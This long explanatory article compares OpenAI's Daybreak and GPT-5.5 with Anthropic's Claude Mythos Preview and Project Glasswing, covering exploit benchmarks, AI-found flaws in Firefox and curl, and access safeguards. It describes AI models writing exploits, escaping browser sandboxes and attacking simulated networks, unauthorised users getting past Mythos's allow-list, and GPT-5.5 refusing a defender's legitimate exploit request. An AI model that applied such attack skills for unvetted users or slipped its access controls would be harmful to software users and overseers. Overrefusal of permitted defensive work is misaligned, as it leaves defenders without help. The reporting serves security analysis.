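# OpenAI's Daybreak compared with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

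## The two launches and the ideas needed to compare them

Project Glasswing and Daybreak are programmes that supply artificial intelligence to people who defend software against attack. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI launched Daybreak on May 11. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it withheld from general release because of the model's skill at hacking. OpenAI offered defenders several levels of access to GPT-5.5, which its paying customers could already use, along with a tool that scans code for flaws and proposes repairs.

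The two announcements also differed in tone. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI's original Daybreak page, *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*, gives no such count and focuses on making software secure from the start. Readers need some computer security vocabulary to judge either announcement, especially the numbers.

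### From a flaw to a fix

In a hypothetical example, three volunteers maintain free code that opens photographs, and thousands of websites use it to handle the pictures their visitors upload. Every photo file begins with the picture's size. The code sets aside that much memory, then copies the picture in without checking that it fits. If the listed size is too small, the code writes past the end of the memory it set aside.

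The missing check is a vulnerability. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. As long as the volunteers do not know about the flaw, it is also called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it.

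On March 3 a researcher asks an AI model to look through the code. The model finds the missing check, builds a photo with a false size note and opens it, and the program crashes. The crash proves that the flaw is real, but it does not give anyone control of a website. Taking control requires an exploit, which is a working attack. In this case, the exploit is a photo whose surplus data lands in exactly the right place to make the website's server run the attacker's commands. Modern systems make this difficult, for instance by shuffling where programs sit in memory, so an attacker often has to combine several flaws.

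A vulnerability can be hard to turn into an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, described a real flaw similar to the invented one, a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg. It let an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory, but the team doubted that anyone could easily exploit it. In the operating system FreeBSD, by contrast, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of a server. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named exploit development as one of the primary reasons Anthropic launched the model through Glasswing instead of releasing it generally.

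Security teams usually rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, recent versions of the system class scores below 4 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. The photo flaw, which lets a stranger take over a server by uploading a picture, would probably be critical. But NIST stresses that the score measures severity, not risk, and the same flaw endangers hardly anyone on a computer that never opens outside files. The score also depends on what the scorer knows. When a software maker announces a flaw without giving any details, NIST's analysts assume the worst and enter a 10.

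This matters for Anthropic's figure of "thousands" of high-severity flaws, which in April rested mostly on the model's own ratings. Carlini and colleagues admitted that they could not be certain of those ratings, but reported a spot check in which human experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of cases. That is decent evidence that the model was not inflating its findings wholesale, though the experts were Anthropic's own contractors. The software's maintainers may rate the flaws differently, and Anthropic's public dashboard now separately lists the severity assigned by Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer (Anthropic, 2026).

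The researcher now has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the flaw at once would warn the websites, but it would also warn attackers before a fix exists. Most researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately and withholding the details until there is a fix. *CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, divides the process into phases that the invented case roughly follows. On March 4 the researcher writes to the volunteers. They reproduce the crash, prioritise it over their other work, and write a patch, a change to the code that rejects any photo whose size note is false. They release the patch on April 20. The flaw also gets a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability.

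Researchers commonly set a deadline so that a slow maintainer cannot delay disclosure indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90 days, and adds 30 days for users to install the patch if the fix comes in time (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Under that rule, the volunteers had until June 2, but they finished early, so the researcher publishes the full details on May 20. Anthropic also uses a 90-day deadline for now. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws it reports on January 1, 2027.

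A patch protects only the people who install it. On April 21 most of the websites still run the old code, and anyone can read the patch and see where the missing check was. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call a flaw in this state an N-day and use "patch gap" for the period before users update. They consider N-days in some ways the more dangerous kind of flaw. So the number of flaws found is a rather poor measure of how much safer anyone has become. A few weeks after the Daybreak launch, OpenAI similarly argued in *Daybreak* (2026) that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

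### Why the same skill serves both sides

On March 3 the researcher read the code, spotted the missing check and built the photo that crashes the program. A criminal would have done the same, and only the letter of March 4 distinguishes the two. People in the field call this "dual-use". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates it with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to repair the code or from a thief who has copied it.

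Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was by accident something like a model that could find and repair flaws but not exploit them. It found serious flaws in a great deal of software but could rarely turn one into an attack. The next model, Mythos Preview, could also write exploits, although Carlini and colleagues wrote that they never explicitly trained it to do so. The ability came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at patching.

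Exploits are useful to defenders too. Someone reading the FreeBSD code might well have dismissed that flaw, assuming that a standard protection against such overflows would stop any attack. The working exploit showed that the protection did not cover that piece of code. Exploits can also help a maintainer with 500 reports and time for only 20 identify which flaws an attacker can use.

It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. People in security once feared that fuzzers would help attackers. They did, but fuzzers are now a routine part of defence. The researchers expect the same of language models in the long run, though they concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release their models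 carelessly. The analogy is reasonable but loose, because a fuzzer only finds the crash and a human expert has to write the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview could do both.

A company that sells such a model tries to limit the harm with layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords. It also runs classifiers, automatic filters that look for signs of an attack in what users send and receive. *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI guide for developers from the time of its earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex, explained that the company diverted high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Account monitoring is another layer, which can detect users who keep trying.

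These filters can also block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking the ordinary GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw, as a defender might do to check that a fix works. The model declines and offers a scanner for out-of-date versions instead. To address this, OpenAI verified users' identities and relaxed the filters for those who passed. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

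Anthropic instead restricted who could use Mythos Preview at all. It wanted to release models of that class widely one day, but said it first had to make progress on safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model.

### The dates

OpenAI's policy began two months before Glasswing, which is easy to miss when one looks only at the two launches.

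- February 5, 2026: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot. Verified defenders meet fewer refusals, and the company sets aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.
- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on the same day.
- April 14: OpenAI adds tiers to Trusted Access and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.4 model with looser refusals. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it could also analyse finished programs without their source code, and that only vetted security firms, organisations and researchers could use it at first.
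- April 23: OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding agent, as announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Developers who build the model into their own products get it a day later.
- May 7: OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, to defenders of critical infrastructure.
- May 11: OpenAI launches Daybreak, a date given in IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*.

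Much of Daybreak was in place before its launch on May 11. GPT-5.5 had been out for 18 days and its Cyber version for four. Codex Security, the tool that scans code and proposes fixes, had been in research preview since March. The three levels of access on the Daybreak page match those OpenAI published on May 7 nearly word for word. The launch gathered these pieces under one name, together with partner companies and an invitation to organisations to request a scan of their code. Anthropic, by contrast, officially announced Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing, the programme built around it, together on April 7.

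### Models and programmes

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models that also write essays and business software, and one can compare them by giving both the same test. Project Glasswing and Daybreak are programmes, so it makes sense to compare them by whom they admit, on what terms, and what comes of the work. Glasswing consisted of access to Mythos Preview, up to $100 million in credits for using it, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and a promise to share lessons. Daybreak, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* rightly called an initiative, combined OpenAI's models with Codex and a network of partners.

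Press coverage often mixed programmes with models. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* pairs Daybreak, a programme, with Mythos, a model. This could lead readers to ask which is better at hacking, but that comparison should be between two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

In May, the preview model GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in which requests it would carry out, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every test. On June 22, OpenAI replaced the preview with a version that was both more capable and more permissive. A May test of GPT-5.5 is therefore a fair guide to the preview's skill, but a poor guide to the June version's.

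The programmes also changed after the spring, when the contrast between the two companies was sharpest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two new access tiers and newer model that OpenAI introduced on August 10. On October 6 Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into one of three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, which security professionals can apply to join.

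The two launches differed in access, partners and framing. Anthropic kept its model from the public and chose which organisations could use it, while OpenAI sold its model widely and relaxed the safeguards step by step for users who verified their identity. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in both programmes, but Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose operating systems and browsers much of the world uses, joined only Anthropic's. Anthropic presented Glasswing as an urgent attempt to get ahead of a danger that its own model had revealed, while OpenAI presented Daybreak as a better way to build software.

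## What Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could do in tests

Anthropic's stricter treatment of Mythos Preview is easier to defend if the model was much more dangerous than GPT-5.5 than if the two were about equal. In the spring of 2026, people argued for both views, and each side cited test results.

Much of the disagreement disappears when vulnerability discovery and exploit development are considered separately. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 in exploit development by perhaps three or four months of ordinary progress. It is much less clear whether it was also better at finding flaws, and most of the evidence on this compares it with older models, not GPT-5.5.

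### The British government's tests

The most widely quoted comparison came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Its shorter tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The model must find a weakness and then exploit it, so the score reflects both skills combined.

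In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI then tested GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

The Decoder's article does not explain why Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6%, but some arithmetic suggests that the drop is trivial. AISI ran the expert puzzles five times per model in April. All four scores in the later comparison, including 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, match what 21 puzzles with five runs each would produce. If that guess is right, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three successes in 105 attempts, and Mythos Preview had lost about five since April. A new set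 of runs or a change to a single puzzle could easily cause that drop, so it is safest to treat 73% and 68.6% as the same result.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence, so AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps, which include exploring the network, finding weak points, stealing login details, moving between machines and finally reaching a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and ends in an industrial control system.

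Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, in 2 of 10. Both completed about 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Neither finished Cooling Tower. Both got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about their skill with the equipment itself.

The Decoder concluded that Anthropic may not have needed its extra caution. The title of the Schneier on Security post *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) overstates what the tests showed. AISI measured how well the models break into small systems it had built to be vulnerable, which is weak evidence of how well they find unknown flaws in a large, real program.

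The ranges were also easy targets, with no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An alarm may stop an intruder in a real attack, but in The Last Ones the model can continue. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access, and declined to say whether it could attack a well-defended one. However, the scores may be too low in one respect, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

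### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview that tied with GPT-5.5 was an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. AISI later received a newer one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

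| AISI test | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert puzzles | 68.6% (73% in April) | 71.4% | no score published in May |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), identified the stronger version as the one that Glasswing's members received on April 7. The people who called the two models equal were right about the tests they cited, but those tests compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker model than the one Anthropic had decided to restrict.

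Ten attempts per model is still a small sample. If two equally good models finished nine runs out of twenty between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance more than a third of the time. GPT-5.5's count rose from two to three between the comparisons, though AISI mentions no new version of the model. Mythos Preview did better on both Cooling Tower and The Last Ones, which strengthens the case, but the ranges alone would not prove that it was the better attacker.

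The puzzles could not show which model was stronger either, because some had become too easy for both. AISI times human experts on its puzzles, or asks experts to estimate the time, and then works out how long a task each model can complete with 80% reliability. That length had doubled every 4.7 months for the best models since late 2024. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, but AISI could not say how far above. Six of its puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

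### Turning a known flaw into an attack

CyberGym, a popular benchmark, has the same problem. The model is given a description of one of 1,507 old flaws and must produce an input that crashes the program. This task falls somewhere between the two skills, because the model does not have to discover the flaw or take control of anything.

Anthropic published scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. The test was almost certainly CyberGym, though the computer scientist Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the figures without naming it. Anthropic later revised the Opus score to 74%, which cuts the gap almost in half. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions of flaws are too vague for anyone to use, which would cap scores at about 95%, and suspected that the real cap is lower. The best models can crash the program in some way more than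 95% of the time, but the instructions don't make clear that the crash must come from the described flaw, so a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with hacking skill.

Two newer benchmarks require a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 real flaws: 520 in everyday programs, 193 in the core of the Linux operating system and the rest in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use them to run its own commands. *ExploitGym* reports 157 working exploits for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. Many of the flaws probably cannot give an attacker control at all; the ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% can. On that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable flaws and GPT-5.5 on about 21%.

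The gap is far wider on *ExploitBench* (2026), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in V8. Each model gets the engine's source code, tools to rebuild it and instructions not to give up. The benchmark measures how far the model progresses through 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. Near the bottom, the model only triggers the flaw. Higher up, it can read and change memory that should be off limits, then break out of the isolated area meant to contain the damage. At the top, it can run any code.

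In the main set of runs, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any. Mythos Preview broke out of the fenced-off area on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. The difference is too large to be explained by luck, although cost is a factor. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* also found Mythos Preview far ahead in runs with occasional human hints, but very expensive.

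Mythos Preview led by 157 to 120 on ExploitGym and by 18 to 0 on ExploitBench, and the difference is probably due in part to software defences. According to Epoch AI, the ExploitGym scores come from runs with the usual defences switched off, while ExploitBench leaves them on. Many models can exploit a flaw in undefended software, but Mythos Preview's advantage seems to grow when an exploit has to get past several layers of defence. Cheng and colleagues said this ability had worried them.

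Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. It adapted the method behind its general index of AI capability, which puts scores from different tests on one scale. It then compared each new model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The Mythos Preview of April 7 was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

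A model on the old trend would have matched GPT-5.5 in late July 2026 and Mythos Preview in early November, which gives Mythos Preview a lead of three or four months. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but this is weaker evidence that the models are equal than it looks, because much of the uncertainty is presumably in the trend line, which is the same for both.

The index is imprecise. Epoch AI read some scores off published charts. Most of the tests count a single attempt, but OpenAI's own cyber ranges count a success if any of 16 attempts works. Much of Mythos Preview's advantage comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, in which models steal simulated money from copies of cryptocurrency contracts that real thieves had robbed. But the index may also understate that advantage, because it leaves out the three successes on Cooling Tower, for which AISI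 did not publish the average number of steps. None of this seems likely to reverse the order of the two models, though it could well change the number of months between them.

This lead gave Anthropic a decent reason to be more cautious in April than OpenAI was two weeks later. On ExploitBench's main runs, Mythos Preview could often take over a browser engine, while GPT-5.5 never did. But because the lead was short, withholding the model could help for only a few months, until someone else had one like it. That is roughly what happened. GPT-5.6 was out by August, and according to OpenAI's own figures, which the security company Penligent quotes, the widely available GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, just behind Mythos Preview's 74.2%. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 had reached 78%.

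### Finding flaws in Firefox and curl

Exploit tests start from a flaw that is given to the model, whereas finding one in real software means searching hundreds of thousands of lines of code that may contain none. In June, the best models already had nearly top scores on every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so most of the evidence on discovery comes from people who used Mythos Preview on their own programs.

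Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced that version 150 of the Firefox web browser contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Two releases earlier, work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. One of the new bugs, which fuzzers had missed for years, was in how Firefox handled tables on web pages. If a cell was set to stretch to the bottom of a table and the page then added more than 65,535 rows, the row count became too large for the space Firefox had set aside for it.

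The twelvefold increase in fixes cannot be credited to the new model alone, because Mozilla's engineers also built a harness between the two counts. A harness is software that points a model at a particular file, lets it write and run tests, and discards suspected flaws that it cannot reproduce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and the harness, and reports that even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of unknown flaws once it ran inside one.

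Mozilla's figures for April help a little to separate the two. It fixed 423 security flaws that month, including the 271 found by Mythos Preview and 41 reported by outsiders. The other 111 were split roughly evenly between Mythos Preview finds fixed in other releases, finds by other models in the same harness, and finds by older methods such as fuzzing. So Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes and the other models for about 37. That favours Mythos Preview, though the breakdown doesn't account for how long each model ran or which model examined which files first.

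The 271 flaws are also weak evidence about exploits. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low, but it bases a high rating on how the program crashes, and its engineers generally do not build an exploit to check. A single high-rated flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website inside its own sealed compartment. Some of the reports assumed that an attacker had already taken over one compartment and needed a way out. AISI's ranges were undefended, but Mozilla's logs show the model failing against a defence. It repeatedly tried to escape by a route that human researchers had used in earlier years, and failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

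Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as capable as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla had not seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

Mythos Preview found only one genuine vulnerability in curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to the model through Glasswing, but after waiting for weeks he let someone else with access run the scan. The report arrived on May 6 and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent some hours reviewing them, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), and found that three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a genuine vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities,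 with hardly any mistakes.

Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already checked the same code. Over eight to ten months, they had led to 200 to 300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more or subtler problems than these tools had, and concluded that the hype around it was "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier problems to find, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other code.

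Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview was able to find. That may be right, but many flaws remained. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), written after a meeting in late May, reported twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, a record for the project, and by November the year's total had reached 81. Most of those flaws were probably already in the code on May 6. Either Mythos Preview could not detect them, or one scan by one person was not thorough enough. The curl case is good evidence that the model does not find every flaw, but it doesn't show much about how the model ranks against its rivals.

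Epoch AI counted the flaws that 21 large software makers announced, and found that in May serious ones were 262% above their 2025 level. But Glasswing's members had free credits, and people who spend far more on searching will find more flaws, even with the tools they had before.

### Could small models have found the same flaws?

One challenge came from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tried detected the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was harder. Only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of reasoning, and another classified the code as robust.

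Fort acknowledged that the models did not have to search for the flaw, since they were given the faulty function and some background on what it does. A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated that check with six models, three times each. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but three of them also reported it every time in the repaired code, and only one got the repaired code right on all three tries. If a model reports the flaw in both versions, its correct answer on the old code is weak evidence that it can detect the flaw.

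Semgrep, another security company, tested the step that Fort had skipped. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire file containing each of the two flaws. Each model had eight tries, and none gave a fully correct answer. The models did much better when Semgrep narrowed the task to the faulty function, so most of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. In all eight tries at the narrowed task on the FreeBSD flaw, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the right function and how an attacker could get around a length check.

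Software can do some of that searching. *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns* describes a test in which GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 worked through files in chunks and could consult the rest of the code. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three. Re-running a famous case involves some hindsight, but the test suggests that models already on sale in April could find at least part of what Anthropic had presented, if someone set them up well and paid for the search. According to Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE's system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it with Mythos Preview.

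Even Fort acknowledged Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. The FreeBSD flaw leaves an attacker room for only about 304 bytes of data. Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000, so it split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort gave the small models the same problem, none proposed this solution, although several suggested other approaches that looked plausible but that he did not test.

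### False alarms and missing comparisons

In April, nobody outside Glasswing could check much of this. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She objected that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing automated tools and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports flaws that are not real). She added that withholding the model suited Anthropic's image and kept independent experts from testing the company's claims.

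Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that without the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output, readers could not tell whether Anthropic's showcase examples were typical. The objection was fair, because Anthropic's spot check of severity ratings did not measure false alarms.

By May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of Mythos Preview's findings in open-source software and accepted 90.8% as real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. That is a low false-alarm rate for this kind of work. But the firms had reviewed less than a tenth of the findings, and the acceptance rate would overstate the model's accuracy if Anthropic had sent them the most convincing ones first.

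Users had mixed experiences with Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran it on more than fifty of its own code repositories and called it a real step forward, but warned that it works too differently from earlier models for an easy like-for-like comparison. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare, like curl's maintainers, saw few false alarms, and suggests this is because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. If that is right, the model's lead in exploit development also makes finding flaws faster, because people waste less time on false alarms. But Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, based on more than 500 hours of testing by another security company, described the findings as noisy and needing heavy checking, and reported that the same input could produce different results.

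Whether a report is a false alarm also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 reports. Anthropic does not seem to name the model the service used. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team accepted five reports as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, while the other four described no bug. So about nine in ten reports described real bugs, including the one in nine that the team accepted as vulnerabilities.

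The comparison that Khlaaf asked for came later, in August, when Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested an unspecified version of Mythos on a single type of flaw, where a website lets users open other people's records, for example by changing a number in the address. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four programs. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), which placed it 15th of 17. Of the flaws it reported, 80% were real, which placed it fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did better on both measures, with 29.4% found and 83.3% of its reports correct.

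Mythos did badly in Semgrep's test, but the test was lopsided. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and it graded Mythos by a different method from the rest. Semgrep also sells a competing product. The test's most useful result may be a side experiment in which the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three harnesses as in the worst. Because the harness can make that much difference, the Firefox and curl results don't show how GPT-5.5 would have done in Mythos Preview's place. Finding out would require running both models in Mozilla's harness, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget.

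## How Anthropic controlled access to Mythos

Mythos Preview was only a few months ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but Anthropic restricted access to its hacking abilities for longer than that. Most security professionals outside Project Glasswing could not apply to use a Mythos model directly until October 6, 2026, six months after the launch. The public got the model's other abilities in June, when Anthropic released a successor with filters that block most security work.

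### The terms in April

Anthropic decided who got access to Mythos Preview. On April 7 it gave the model to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It invited only open-source maintainers to apply, through a separate programme called Claude for Open Source.

Anthropic offered the model through its own API, the interface that a customer's software uses to call a model, and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Being a customer of these services did not guarantee access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon offered the model in a single region, Northern Virginia, to organisations on an allow-list, which its account teams contacted directly.

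Members could scan their own software and open-source code. Anthropic also expected them to test finished programs without the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks authorised by a system's owner. Penetration testers often need exploits, so members got access to the exploit-writing ability that had made Anthropic withhold the model. Anthropic published little about what it required of members. The April announcement lists no security requirements, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from June 2, mentions only that new members had to meet security requirements before getting access.

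Members paid nothing at first, because Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $125 per million output tokens, which it writes. In its tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber range, which would cost $2,500 if all were input and $12,500 if all were output. A real run would probably be near the lower end, because a model working on a long task reads far more than it writes. For example, 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,500. These are rough estimates from the list prices and ignore any discounts.

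An attempt at The Last Ones would cost $3,500, the same as paying a human expert $175 an hour for the 20 hours AISI estimated the work would take, though the model often failed. A serious criminal group could afford that, so the protection came from Anthropic's choice of customers, not the price.

### Unauthorised users

A few people apparently got past the allow-list on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7 and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.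 The demonstration suggests the access still worked while Bloomberg was reporting.

Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic's reply did not confirm that the access had occurred.

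The evidence that the group gained access is fairly strong, but the evidence that it did no harm is weaker, because Bloomberg's source also said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Even on the most charitable interpretation, Anthropic vetted its customers carefully but still had a problem at a supplier.

### Testing safeguards on a weaker model

Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on a weaker Opus model before it released any Mythos-class model widely. A filter can mistakenly block a defender or let an attacker through, and engineers learn about both errors from real users. An attacker who gets past the filter on an Opus model gets much less help with exploits than one who reaches Mythos Preview.

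Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model with the new safeguards, whereas Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked cyber requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the Opus 4.7 safeguards automatically detected and blocked requests that suggested a prohibited or high-risk use. Security professionals whose work triggered them could apply to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program, which was running by May 22. That version had a single level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models.

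Testing the safeguards on Opus 4.7 was a sensible way to find errors at lower risk, but it probably made the safeguards look more effective than they were. Criminals have more to gain from bypassing them on a Mythos model, so they would try harder.

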